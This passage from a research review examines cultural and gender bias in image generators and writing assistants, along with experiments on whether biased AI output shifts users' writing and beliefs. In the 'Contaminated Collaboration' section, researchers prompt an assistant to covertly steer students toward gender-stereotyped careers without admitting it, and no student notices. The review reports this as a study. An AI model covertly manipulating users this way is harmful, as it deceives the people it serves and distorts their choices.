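People often change language and place together, for example by asking in Thai for a scene in Thailand. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately. It tested six recent systems with English and Chinese prompts for 960 everyday situations, such as a teacher and students talking in a classroom. Some prompts named the United States or China, and others named no country. Three of the systems also received prompts in Hindi and Thai.

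A panel of AI models judged which cultural values each image expressed. A teacher leaning in to listen to a student, for example, counted as "low power distance", meaning a preference for equality over hierarchy. Each value has two opposite poles, A and B, and the team scored each system as follows:

*S* = (images showing only A − images showing only B) ÷ (images showing A, B or both)

The score runs from −1 to 1. Switching from English to Chinese changed no value by more than 0.09 on average. Replacing the United States with China in the prompt raised power distance by 0.31 in English and 0.28 in Chinese. The country named in the prompt had more influence than the prompt's language, but naming China mostly changed the strength of a preference rather than its direction.

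This result depends on judges whose ratings agreed only moderately with people's (a kappa of 0.65 on 60 images). The team's two methods of gathering evidence also produced opposite results for one of the six values. Language could still affect clothes or scenery more than it affects values. Lyu and colleagues ran several of the systems with automatic prompt rewriting switched on, so the experiment doesn't show how much the rewriting contributed.

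### What rewriting adds

Urman and colleagues built a benchmark called WORLDVIEW to measure what rewriting adds. It has 280 English requests on 14 topics, including housing, religion, policing and advertising. Each request appears once without a country and then in 31 combinations of language and place, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian, for a total of 8,960 prompts in 15 languages.

The team sent the prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025 and to Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5 in spring 2026. All three systems let developers see the rewritten prompts. DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 always rewrote them in English, whatever the language of the original. If their image generators receive only the rewritten text, the original prompt's language can affect the image only through the rewriter, so the results from open models may not apply to these products. GPT Image 1.5 left 52.6% of its rewritten prompts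 in languages other than English, and the researchers translated these into English for analysis.

Their first measure, markedness, is the one that put the United States closest to the default and Finland among the furthest from it:

CMS(*p*, *m*, *c*) = 1 − cos(*e*(*p*, *m*, ∅), *e*(*p*, *m*, *c*))

Here *p* is the request, *m* the system, *c* the language and place, and *e* the list of numbers representing the rewritten text. The symbol ∅ stands for the English prompt with no country. Germany was the least marked place after the United States and the United Kingdom.

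Because the baseline is in English, markedness reflects both language and place. The comparison is fairest for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, whose prompts are also in English. To separate the two effects for Finland, researchers would also need to test "a living room" in Finnish and "a living room in Finland" in English. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that place would matter more, but their study measured values in images, not the wording of prompts.

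It is also unclear what score would count as no difference. A language model rarely rewrites a prompt the same way twice, so even two rewrites of the same request would score above zero. The low scores for the United States may partly reflect this variation. Comparing repeated rewrites of the baseline would show how much.

### How the flattening score works

The second measure tests whether the rewriter adds the same few words to everything. Urman and colleagues listed the words that each rewrite added, leaving out place names. They then gave a word a high distinctiveness score if the rewriter added it often for one place but rarely for others. The flattening score averages two shares:

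prevalence = distinctive added words ÷ all different added words

spread = prompts with at least one of the ten most distinctive words ÷ all prompts

CFS = (prevalence + spread) ÷ 2

Suppose a system adds 1,000 different words for a country and 200 of them are distinctive, so prevalence is 0.20. If at least one of the top ten appears in 252 of the 280 rewritten prompts, spread is 0.90. The flattening score is (0.20 + 0.90) ÷ 2 = 0.55, the same as GPT Image's score for Finland in Swedish.

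Urman and colleagues write that they chose the arithmetic mean over the geometric mean to penalise an imbalance between the two shares. It does the reverse, as these invented cases show:

| Prevalence | Spread | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

With the arithmetic mean, a place with few distinctive words can still get a high score if those words turn up everywhere. Swiss and Nordic settings, for example, had a prevalence of only 15–22%, but their high spread put their scores among the highest. A geometric mean could change the ranking considerably.

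But a geometric mean would not necessarily be better, because prevalence is an odd measure of flattening. A rewriter that mentioned Finland's trams, schools and summer cottages would use more distinctive words than one that mentioned only snow, so it would have a higher prevalence despite flattening Finland less. Spread is closer to what flattening means, and the Swiss and Nordic result still holds by that measure.

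A smaller problem with spread is that the team removed country names but kept regional labels such as "nordic" and "scandinavian", which are both among GPT Image's top ten words for Finland. A rewritten prompt for "a Nordic office" therefore counts towards flattening even if the office is ordinary. Leaving these labels out would show how much of the spread comes from details such as snow and birch trees.

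### Why "Western-centric" is a poor label for these results

Swiss and Nordic settings had the highest flattening scores, and the United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest on average. Australia also had a small set of distinctive words spread across most of its prompts. These results don't divide the West from the rest of the world, although the paper's abstract describes non-Western and non-English-speaking places as flattened.

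"US-centred" describes the markedness results better than "Western-centric", but it doesn't explain why Romania was stereotyped less than Switzerland. Switzerland, Finland and Australia all have a strong tourist image, which may matter more than whether a country is Western. Even the United States got some clichés, including "suburban", "picket" and "baseball" in DALL-E 3's rewrites.

Similar scores don't imply similar harm. Snow and birch trees are common in Finland, though not every advertisement needs them. For Egypt, "pyramid" was the most distinctive word in all three systems. DALL-E 3's distinctive words also included "sphinx" and "papyrus", and GPT Image's included "pharaonic" and "ancient". Urman and colleagues conclude that the systems reduce present-day Egypt to pharaonic imagery. That conclusion fits DALL-E 3 best, since Imagen's list also includes koshary, a popular dish, and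 feluccas, sailing boats used on the Nile.

### Testing whether rewriting changes the picture

Even when a rewritten prompt contains stereotypes, the image generator might have drawn the same stereotyped image from the original prompt. To test whether rewriting makes a difference, Urman and colleagues used two open models without a rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2. They gave each model the original prompts and the versions that GPT-5.4 nano, a small language model, had rewritten for GPT Image. They kept all other settings the same.

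The test covered only the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, with every prompt in English so that language could not affect the result. Another model described each picture, and the researchers counted the words in its descriptions. The table shows how often some of these words appeared. A dash means the paper lists no significant change for that model.

| Place and word | FLUX.2, original | FLUX.2, rewritten | SDXL, original | SDXL, rewritten |
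|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: "jack", as in Union Jack | 11.7% | 39.8% | 1.8% | 17.9% |
| UK: "decker", as in double-decker | 5.5% | 16.1% | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| Australia: "desert" | 0% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 9.6% |
| India: "kurta" | 7.8% | 16.7% | – | – |
| India: "unpaved" | – | – | 6.7% | 0% |
| US: "suburban" | 1.8% | 12.9% | – | – |

This is strong evidence that the rewritten text added clichés to the pictures, because nothing else changed. Some clichés also appeared without rewriting. For India, the image models drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts, while rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Rewriting also removed unpaved roads from SDXL's pictures of India. Urman and colleagues describe these roads as a generic detail, but unpaved roads are also a common stereotype of poorer countries, so rewriting may have replaced one stereotype with another.

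The word counts are more informative than the overall scores. In FLUX.2, rewriting raised markedness most for the United States, by a median of 0.084, compared with 0.033 for India. Yet flattening for the United States rose by only about 1%, probably because any added detail, cultural or not, moves a picture away from the baseline. A rewrite of the same length with no cultural details would be a useful control.

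The flattening scores in this test also need correcting. The score is the average of two shares, prevalence and spread, so it cannot exceed 1, yet the UK's score in FLUX.2 rose from 0.85 to 1.29. The team apparently added the two shares here without dividing by two. This doesn't affect the relative increase, which was 52% for the UK in FLUX.2 and 34% in SDXL.

The experiment doesn't measure how much rewriting contributes in the commercial products, whose image generators may respond differently. In those products, on average 33–46% of the words most distinctive of a place's pictures were also among the most distinctive words in its rewritten prompts. Rewriting may not have caused all of this overlap, since the generators could have drawn some of the same things even if the rewritten prompts hadn't mentioned them.

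Urman and colleagues extended the test to Switzerland with the same two open models. They compared images from three versions of each prompt: a German, French or Italian translation, an English prompt ending "in Switzerland", and a rewrite of that English prompt. Rewriting introduced words such as "fondue" and "lederhosen", although lederhosen are more typical of Bavaria and Austria. The words that distinguished the translated prompts from the English ones, such as "billboard" and "stovetop", had little to do with Swiss culture.

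When only the rewriting changed, the median difference between descriptions was 0.78 in SDXL and 0.69 in FLUX.2. When the language changed too, it was 0.85–0.89 in SDXL and 0.71–0.75 in FLUX.2. These figures don't measure how much of the difference each change caused, because two pictures from the same prompt would also differ. The Swiss test also never rewrote German, French or Italian prompts directly, as a commercial system would.

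## Studies with people whose cultures are depicted

In benchmarks such as CulturalFrames, paid participants score pictures of their own culture. In interviews and workshops, participants often choose the prompts, decide for themselves what makes a picture good, and hear why others disagree. These studies are small, and most of them used models that are now old, but they have uncovered errors that scores and counts of the people shown tend to miss.

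### Focus groups on South Asia and India

For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues held focus groups with 15 people from Pakistan, 13 from India and 8 from Bangladesh. Each person attended two 90-minute sessions with others from the same country. Between sessions, participants suggested subjects a model should be able to depict, and the researchers turned these into 120 prompts for four image models, including DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. Each participant then reviewed 16 to 20 of the resulting images.

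An outsider could easily miss some of the errors. "Heer Ranjha" is a love story about a couple from rural Punjab, but the models drew only a man, who looked to one participant like a north Indian monarch. Pictures of Bangladesh's Language Day contained Hindi text instead of Bengali.

Participants from Pakistan and Bangladesh also complained that the models drew "South Asia" as India. The Indian groups made this point less forcefully. The models depicted India itself as upper-caste and northern by default. A Dalit academic (Dalits are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy) noticed that an image of a Dalit family's Diwali looked like an upper-caste celebration. Participants from oppressed castes described such stereotypes in depth, while others did not mention them, so an Indian panel without Dalit members could have missed them.

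In *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm While Representing Non-western Cultures*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2024) studied only India. They put 25 people from different regions into five groups and ran the participants' own prompts through Stable Diffusion 2.1 as they watched. When someone asked for a middle-class Indian family, every woman wore a sari. A prompt for "Indian people in Western attire" also produced mostly women in saris, which suggests the model was not just filling in a missing detail.

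The researchers use "exoticism" to mean exaggerating certain features of a culture, often at the expense of accuracy. They use "cultural misappropriation" for details that appear in the wrong cultural setting, such as breakfast dishes from different parts of India on one plate.

### What outsiders miss

*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests of cultural images are "thin", a term borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink is that an eye closed, while a thick description explains what the wink meant.

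They worked with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India, who wrote prompts based on their own lives, commented on the pictures alone and then discussed them in four-hour workshops. The researchers deliberately did not define a "good representation". Participants raised five kinds of problem:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Incorrectness | The model cannot draw Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower correctly |
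| Missingness | Pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, never show a beach |
| Specificity | Women in Pakistan wear clothes that look more Arab |
| Coherence | Women wear jewellery at a press club, where they normally go to protest |
| Connotation | Every man in Pakistan has a beard, which suggests a Western stereotype |

Software could check an image of the Lotus Tower against photographs, but judging an image of the press club requires knowing why women go there. Participants sometimes sensed that a picture was wrong but couldn't explain why, saying things like "there's a vibe". Such reactions are hard to turn into scoring rules.

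Participants said that outsiders would miss many of these problems. This is plausible, but the researchers did not check by showing outsiders the same pictures. *Back to the Communities* provides a little direct evidence, and suggests that people from the right country can still be outsiders to the region in a picture. Three Swiss people rated a picture of "a person in Switzerland" for coherence. The two French speakers gave it 5 and 4 out of 5, but the German speaker gave it 1 because the person was wearing Bavarian lederhosen. Automatic prompt rewriting introduced the same mistake in the Swiss experiment described earlier.

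### How users react to pictures of themselves

In *I don't see myself represented here at all* (Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan, 2024), 133 people recruited online viewed 50 Stable Diffusion pictures of "a person", picked 20, and ranked them by how well each matched their expectations. The researchers also measured how similar each picture was to the other 49 to estimate how typical it was of the model's output.

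The picture that participants most often placed near the top was the model's 40th most typical. Participants put the third most typical in the bottom two rows 55 of the 74 times they picked it. Some of the model's most typical pictures were far from what people expected. But the ranking doesn't measure how dissatisfied they were, since someone who liked all 50 pictures would still have had to put some at the bottom.

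The researchers also interviewed 14 users about pictures of their own nationality or gender. Stable Diffusion's filter had blacked out 8 of 50 pictures of Venezuelan women as too sexual, and the Venezuelan interviewee was so angry that she could not start the ranking right away. A non-binary interviewee from the UK said the people in the non-binary pictures looked like "women-lite". Earlier audits had measured the sexualised images, and these interviews show how such images affect someone from the group depicted.

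Two interviews showed that pictures can be broadly accurate about a country and still leave out some of its people. An Indian man from a city thought it made sense for most pictures of Indians to look rural, since most Indians live in the countryside, but he still expected to see one or two people like himself. A woman from an Indigenous community in Bangladesh found the pictures of Bangladeshi women fairly accurate, but nobody in them looked like her.

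Showing groups in proportion to their share of the population would not reliably solve her problem. If a group makes up 1% of a country, a random set of 50 pictures drawn in those proportions will leave it out about 60% of the time. Such a group would have to be shown more often than its share to appear regularly in small sets.

### Western defaults and pictures of Africa

*Back to the Communities* involved 59 people. In spring 2025, 34 of them joined one of three online workshops, and 29 of these described themselves as experts in a relevant field. Workshop groups generated pictures with Google's Gemini, adding cultural details to the prompt step by step. Another 16 people later rated pictures. The remaining nine were presumably members of the research team, who rated pictures of their own cultures.

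The prompt "standard breakfast" almost always produced bacon and eggs, an example of the Western defaults that most participants objected to. One suggestion was for the model to use information about the user, such as location. This might help someone in Nairobi who wants a Kenyan breakfast, but it could replace a Western default with a national one that leaves out Nairobi's Somali residents.

Participants also wanted models to indicate when they lack knowledge of a culture, instead of producing images of chapati or Ethiopian injera when someone asks for canjeero, a Somali flatbread. A Rohingya participant from Myanmar had tried almost every AI platform, and even detailed prompts produced people who did not look Rohingya, so a better default would not have helped.

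The group disagreed about pictures of African children. Gemini first drew "children engaging with technology" in a museum-like setting. When participants changed the prompt to African children, and then to children in a Congolese village, it tended to draw them at school. A participant from South Africa said the village picture reflected everyday economic conditions in rural Africa, and one from Lebanon also thought the output mirrored reality. A participant from the UK objected that the children looked "regimented" and compared the picture to images from the United Nations and aid organisations.

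Both sides could be right, because a picture can accurately show one village and still repeat the familiar imagery of charity photographs. To measure how far the model relies on such scenes, researchers would need to count how often it generates them and compare the result with real schools and homes. They would also need to ask people from the Congo, and the study does not identify any of the three speakers as Congolese.

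For their commentary *The elephant in the room*, Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024) asked Midjourney for pictures of doctors helping children in Africa, and it drew an elephant as the doctor. They use the picture to illustrate stereotypes in global health, but a single picture is not evidence of how common those stereotypes are.

A later study, *'We can see a savage'* (Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues, 2026), examined how Midjourney describes existing photographs. The researchers collected over 3,800 captions for 100 archival photographs of "human zoos", exhibitions that put colonised people on display in Europe and the US from the 1870s to the 1930s. They found what they call a colonial gaze, meaning that the captions described people from the colonisers' point of view:

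| Problem | Share of captions |
|---|---|
| Ignoring or flattening cultural practices | 54.5% |
| Reducing people to ethnic types | 41.6% |
| Presenting people as strange or exotic | 28.4% |
| Presenting people as childlike | 26.8% |
| Describing people as animals or objects | 11.1% |

These percentages don't apply to ordinary photographs, because the exhibitions were designed to make colonised people look inferior. They are most relevant to museums and historians who might use AI to describe their archives. The researchers based the categories on their own reading of the captions, so the study does not show how descendants of the people photographed would judge the captions.

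### Disagreement within a country

In its final stage, *Back to the Communities* tested Gemini on 13 subjects, such as a family, a breakfast and a birthday party, in eight countries. Gemini generated three pictures of each subject for each country, 312 in total. Three people from each country, including one researcher on the project, rated the pictures for realism, stereotypes and demeaning content, and also rated their own emotional reaction.

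Raters saw stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures and found about half of those demeaning. But raters from the same country often disagreed. The table shows their agreement, averaged over seven questions and measured with Krippendorff's alpha, the scale used for CulturalFrames.

| Country | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Pakistan | 0.53 |
| Ireland | 0.42 |
| Kazakhstan | 0.36 |
| Switzerland | 0.29 |
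| Uganda | 0.28 |
| Mexico | 0.19 |
| South Korea | 0.01 |
| Nigeria | −0.06 |

The averages don't show that agreement differed greatly between some questions. Irish raters largely agreed on whether pictures reflected real life (0.73) but not on whether they contained stereotypes (0.01). All three Swiss raters said that every picture contained stereotypes and that none was demeaning. Without these two unanimous questions, average Swiss agreement falls to 0.01.

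Alpha can also overstate disagreement. The Nigerian group's alpha for demeaning content was 0.00, but its members called only 3% of the pictures demeaning, so they must have given the same answer most of the time.

The researchers suggest that age or gender explains some of the disagreement. In the South Korean group, only the youngest rater found several pictures demeaning, including one that she felt promoted double eyelids as a beauty standard. The other two raters were both 57. But the youngest rater was also the project's researcher, so her work on cultural bias could also explain the difference.

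Both countries' pictures were stereotyped, but the Swiss and Ugandan groups disagreed about the effects. Swiss raters thought the pictures matched the idealised image that Switzerland itself promotes to tourists, and felt that their country had more control over its image. Ugandan raters found 60% of their pictures demeaning and worried that grass-thatched huts would put tourists off. This is a reason to consider the narrow vocabulary that prompt rewriting adds for Switzerland less harmful than similarly narrow vocabulary for a poorer country.

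### What small groups can establish

One argument for qualitative evaluation is that researchers usually choose the categories to measure, and Qadri and colleagues point out that skin tone, a common choice, may not be an important social division in every culture. Knowing why people dislike an image also helps developers choose a remedy. For example, making a picture sharper will not help if Mexicans dislike it because the clothes look like a costume.

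*Back to the Communities* began as an attempt to build a benchmark from a list of cultural elements. Workshop participants, especially those with expertise in cultural studies, warned against a universal test, and the researchers switched to group discussions supported by ratings.

The main objection to these studies is that small, self-selected groups cannot show how common a problem is. With three raters per country, one unusually strict or lenient person could change the share of pictures rated demeaning by up to 33 percentage points. The gap between Uganda's 60% and Nigeria's 3% may therefore depend heavily on who took part. Researchers also recruited many participants through their own networks, and people who volunteer to discuss cultural bias may notice it more readily than others.

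These studies cannot be used to rank models either. The ratings in *Back to the Communities* cover only Gemini, and Qadri and colleagues state that their 2023 focus groups were not a systematic evaluation of any model. Discussion also changes how people judge images. A Sri Lankan participant in the 2025 workshops said that after talking together, everyone would have "a more keen eye" for the next picture. Discussion is useful for finding errors, but ratings given afterward are no longer independent.

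The two approaches therefore work best in sequence. Workshop participants can discover that Gemini shows Swiss people in Bavarian dress, and a larger survey can then measure how often Gemini and other models do this. Qadri and colleagues also favour combining thick and thin evaluations.

### Who speaks for a culture

Eligibility rules affect which complaints researchers hear. The 2023 focus groups on South Asia accepted people living abroad, while Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues required participants to have grown up in India or to have spent no more than ten years outside it. In *Back to the Communities*, Irish people living abroad reacted more strongly to repeated pictures of people drinking Guinness than those living in Ireland did, because they associated the pictures with slights they had experienced abroad. A panel of only residents might underestimate that harm.

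Participants' class can also affect which images they object to. Qadri and colleagues required participants to speak English and acknowledge that their sample may largely reflect upper-class people in cities, who may object to pictures of villages that rural residents would find familiar. Recruiting from narrower groups helps, but the researchers warn that even a category like "Dalit" can hide inequalities among its members. Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan interviewed no more than two people per country and refused to treat them as spokespeople for it, since that would repeat the generalisation they criticise in the model.

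People from the same culture also want different things from a picture. In the 2025 workshop in Pakistan, some participants wanted modern, flattering scenes to counter stereotypes, while others wanted the pictures to include stray cats and electricity poles. One said that ambassadors would prefer the flattering version. Part of this disagreement depends on the picture's purpose, since a tourist brochure and a news report might reasonably use different pictures.

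Some disagreements disappear when people judge a set of pictures instead of one. One Pakistani participant defended pictures of women in traditional clothes, saying they represented most women. Another replied that one picture in four could show a woman from a more modern part of society, a mix that could satisfy both. But the right mix depends on the place. A participant from Kashmir, where most people are Muslim, said that adding women in hijabs made pictures less diverse there, and asked for Muslim women without hijabs and women of other religions.

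Making images more varied doesn't resolve whether a model should depict a community at all. A participant in *Back to the Communities* suggested that models should refuse to draw small communities that don't want AI companies to use their information. A developer who did this would still have to decide who can refuse on a community's behalf, and what to do for members who, like the Rohingya participant, want to see their culture in the pictures.

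## Experiments on whether biased output changes what users write and believe

The Ugandan raters in *Back to the Communities* worried that pictures of grass-thatched huts would put tourists off. Showing the pictures to Ugandans cannot test this, because the worry is about what tourists will think. To show that biased output causes harm, researchers have to establish that people encounter it (exposure), that it changes what they write or think (uptake), and that the change lasts after they stop using the tool or seeing the picture. Audits of models provide evidence only about exposure. Experiments on uptake deliberately show people biased output, so they reveal little about how often people would otherwise encounter it.

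### An assistant with instructions to stereotype

Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (*Contaminated Collaboration*, 2026) gave 123 university students a short biography of an undergraduate and asked them to write a career plan for that person. Each of the four biographies had a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns.

One group wrote without AI. Another used an assistant based on Llama 3.3, with a system prompt to suggest careers based on the person's experience and skills. A third used the same model, prompted to steer men toward typically male jobs and women toward typically female ones without admitting it. Students with an assistant had to send it at least three messages. The researchers then scored the essays with Wan and Chang's agency classifier.

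| Condition | Agentic share, essays about men | Agentic share, essays about women | Agency gap (95% range) | Stereotyped job advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 (0.013 to 0.227) | 45% |
| Neutral assistant | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 (−0.054 to 0.122) | 39% |
| Biased assistant | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 (0.150 to 0.330) | 71% |

The biased assistant made the essays about women less agentic and had no clear effect on those about men. It also changed which careers students recommended. A recommendation counted as stereotyped if the person's gender held more than 60% of such jobs in the United States. With the biased assistant, 70% of the essays about women recommended a female-dominated job, compared with 15% with the neutral assistant.

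Each combination of condition and gender had only 19 to 23 essays, so some comparisons are uncertain. The gap was clearly larger with the biased assistant than with the neutral one. The paper reports that it was also significantly larger than without AI, but a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time. The evidence is firmer for the essays about women alone, which were significantly less agentic with the biased assistant than in either other condition.

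Hossain and colleagues also suggest, on weak evidence, that a neutral assistant may reduce students' own stereotyping. The gap shrank mainly because essays about men became less agentic, and the differences from the group without AI are small enough to be due to chance.

The bias in this experiment was also far stronger than models usually show. When the biased assistant wrote career plans by itself, its agency gap was 34 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the neutral assistant. The models Wan and Chang tested, which had no instruction to stereotype, had gaps of about 3 to 6 points. The study therefore shows that an assistant's bias can pass into students' writing, but not how common this is.

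None of the 83 students who used an assistant reported noticing anything unusual. Those with the biased assistant rated its influence on their career recommendations at 3.50 out of 5, slightly below the 3.71 from those with the neutral one. Students who are unaware of a bias are unlikely to correct for it. But students can follow an assistant's advice in one essay without coming to believe it, and the survey measured the assistant's perceived influence, not students' views of women and men.

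### Assistants that had little effect

An earlier classroom and online study found no transfer at all. In *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models* (2023), Wambsganss, Su and colleagues had 231 students write German reviews of business plans. Of these, 139 received suggested sentences from versions of GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, 40 had no help, and 52 in a university class received general writing tips from a simpler system. One of the bias tests scored each word *w* by how often it appeared near male and female words:

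bias(*w*) = log(P(*w* | male words) ÷ P(*w* | female words))

A positive score means the word appears more often near male words. On this and two other tests, gender bias in the students' reviews did not differ significantly between the groups. The models' suggestions also had no measurable bias for the students to pick up.

GPT-2 did have gender bias in the numbers it uses to represent words. The study is therefore evidence that bias inside a model doesn't always reach its users, but it cannot show what happens when biased suggestions do appear. Business plans may also be a poor subject for such a test, because a reviewer has little reason to describe a woman or a man.

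In *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024), 414 people used a phone keyboard to continue seven story openings, such as "I went to the doctor yesterday. The doctor said that". Most of them saw up to three suggested next words at a time. For each story, the researchers biased these suggestions either to follow a stereotype, for example by making the doctor a man, or to go against it. The participants wrote 2,865 stories in total.

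The next table converts the published ratios into women's share of the characters whose gender was clear.

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotypical suggestions | Counter-stereotypical suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 13% | 9% | 42% |
| President | 6% | 3% | 30% |
| Doctor | 14% | 12% | 45% |

Stereotypical suggestions made no significant difference to the characters' gender. The share of presidents who were women halved from 6% to 3%, but the ratios imply only three female presidents in each of those two groups. The share also could not have fallen far, because people writing alone already made almost every president a man.

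Counter-stereotypical suggestions had a much larger effect, although women were still a minority in all three roles. People overrode these suggestions more often than stereotypical ones. Baumler and Daumé treat the result as an upper limit on what better suggestions could achieve, because a real product would not suggest a woman every time. They estimate that if a model suggested female detectives at the US workforce rate of 26.3%, only 17.7% of the detectives in the finished stories would be women. To reach 26.3% in the stories, the model would have to suggest women 52.2% of the time. Both estimates assume that the effect increases linearly between the two extremes in the experiment.

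Hossain and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that biased suggestions increase stereotyping, but its results don't support a claim that strong. The two studies are still compatible. A single suggested word is easy to ignore, whereas a chatbot can suggest a career and give reasons for it. Only 45% of the students' career advice was stereotyped when they wrote without AI, so there was also more room for stereotyping to increase.

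### Writing suggestions and Western style

In both the student and the keyboard experiments, the researchers instructed the model to be biased. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha used GPT-4o without instructions about culture, which is closer to ordinary use. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half the participants saw suggestions of up to ten words as they typed.

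The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations. Texts also became more alike within each country, by 0.26 standard deviations in India and 0.33 in the United States. Some of the convergence between countries may therefore come from everyone using the same stock phrases.

To see whether each group's writing had shifted toward the other's, the team compared texts written with AI in one country with texts written without it in the other. AI brought Indian writing closer to unassisted American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing closer to unassisted Indian writing by 0.12. This is modest evidence of a shift toward American style. Indian writing may have moved further simply because AI supplied more of it (53% of the text, compared with 42% for the Americans). The significance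 tests also treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although they came from 118 people, so the results are less certain than they appear.

A simple classifier trained to tell Indian from American writers was right 90.6% of the time when people wrote without AI suggestions and 83.5% when they wrote with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, barely better than the 55% it would get by always guessing "Indian". The email task was not about food or festivals, so the change went beyond a loss of Indian subject matter. Writers in both countries may have converged on a standard business email rather than on an American style, since GPT-4o often suggested phrases such as "finds you well". Grammar correction probably doesn't explain the change, because errors fell by similar amounts in both countries.

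The texts about festivals show more directly what details can disappear when people write with AI. One participant without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting the house with earthen lamps. Another, who used AI, still mentioned lamps and fireworks but also included generic phrases about "joyous celebrations" and a time of happiness and warmth. The researchers chose these texts as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often such details were lost.

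There is less evidence that the suggestions changed people's choices. GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi first for food and Christmas first for festivals. Among Indian participants, three of the 36 with AI chose sushi, and none of the 24 without it did. Five with AI and three without chose Christmas, nearly the same rate. Indian public figures made up 54% of choices without AI and 44% with it, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small.

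Indian participants finished 35% faster with AI and Americans 30% faster, a difference that was not significant. The claim in the paper's abstract that AI gave Americans greater efficiency gains is true only per accepted suggestion. Indian participants accepted more suggestions and edited them in slightly more of their texts, which is consistent with the suggestions suiting them less well.

### Generated pictures and beliefs about jobs

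Generated pictures could influence people who never use an image generator, because they also appear in advertisements and presentations. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki ran four survey experiments with people in the US for *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024). Participants looked at six generated pictures, answered questions about each, and then made an estimate. In the experiment on gender, the pictures showed accountants, mathematical scientists or tailors, and participants estimated the percentage of men in the job shown. Comparison groups of 135 people made their estimates without seeing any pictures.

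People who saw six men gave higher estimates than the comparison group, and people who saw three men and three women gave lower ones. Sets of six men would be common for many professions with Stable Diffusion XL, which made the pictures. It drew about 90% men or more in 16 of 25 professions, and at a rate of 90%, six randomly chosen pictures would all show men about 53% of the time. Newer tools can also produce lopsided results, as Midjourney did in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*.

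The other three experiments had broadly similar results. Pictures in which every Middle Eastern man had a beard raised estimates of how many Middle Eastern men have one, and pictures in which every Middle Eastern woman covered her hair raised estimates of how many do. However, pictures of only white workers did not significantly change estimates of how many people in a job are white. Telling participants that an artist, rather than AI, had made the pictures made no difference. Estimates were lower after balanced pictures, which AlDahoul and colleagues describe as a reduction in bias, but this is an improvement only if people's estimates were too high before. The sizes of the shifts appear only in a chart, which makes them hard to compare with other results.

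Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured how each person's answers changed after seeing generated pictures. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. The six were a woman and a man from each of three groups (Asian, Black and white). Participants then saw Stable Diffusion pictures of financial managers, three at a time, for 1.5 seconds per set. White men made up 85% of the pictures the model had produced. Afterwards, participants chose again.

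| Pictures shown | White man chosen before | White man chosen after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated financial managers | 32.4% | 38.2% | +5.8 points |
| Abstract patterns | 28.4% | 27.3% | −1.1 points |

The difference between the groups was 0.46 standard deviations, a moderate effect for such brief exposure, and a follow-up experiment replicated the findings. But participants knew they were looking at AI pictures of financial managers and then answered the same question about financial managers, so some may have taken the pictures as a hint about the expected answer. Guilbeault and colleagues also questioned people soon after they saw pictures in an image-search experiment, where the pictures affected estimates of workers' ages.

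### Copying, learning and lasting change

A person can copy a biased suggestion without learning anything from it. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 people, who chose words to describe strangers from photographs of their faces. Participants first did this alone and then with advice they believed came from AI. The researchers prepared the recommendations themselves in two experiments. In the other two, they selected traits and GPT-3.5 wrote descriptions around them.

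Stereotypical advice made people's first impressions more stereotyped. Counter-stereotypical advice reversed the original bias, although it had less influence than stereotypical advice. Similarly, people in the keyboard experiment resisted counter-stereotypical words. In both cases, people could see the advice while answering, so the results don't show whether they would judge the next stranger differently once the advice was gone.

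Another experiment by Glickman and Sharot separates learning from copying, though it tested judgements of emotion instead of a social stereotype. Fifty people decided whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI system that called about 65% of the groups sad. The researchers analysed the answers people gave before seeing the AI's answer for that group, so the participants could not have been copying. The share they called sad rose from 49.9% before they worked with the AI to 56.3% while they did, and reached 61.4% in the last of six rounds, showing that they had picked up the AI's bias.

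All of these effects appeared within a single session. Allan and colleagues' sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and AlDahoul and colleagues asked for estimates immediately after the sixth picture. Glickman and Sharot say that more research is needed on whether the bias persists. Baumler and Daumé cite earlier research in which counter-stereotypical examples changed people's implicit biases briefly, but lasting change was hard to achieve. The effect of a few stereotyped pictures may fade just as quickly. Single-session experiments cannot show whether people who see such pictures every week for years are affected more, though they might be.

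## Trials of debiasing methods for text

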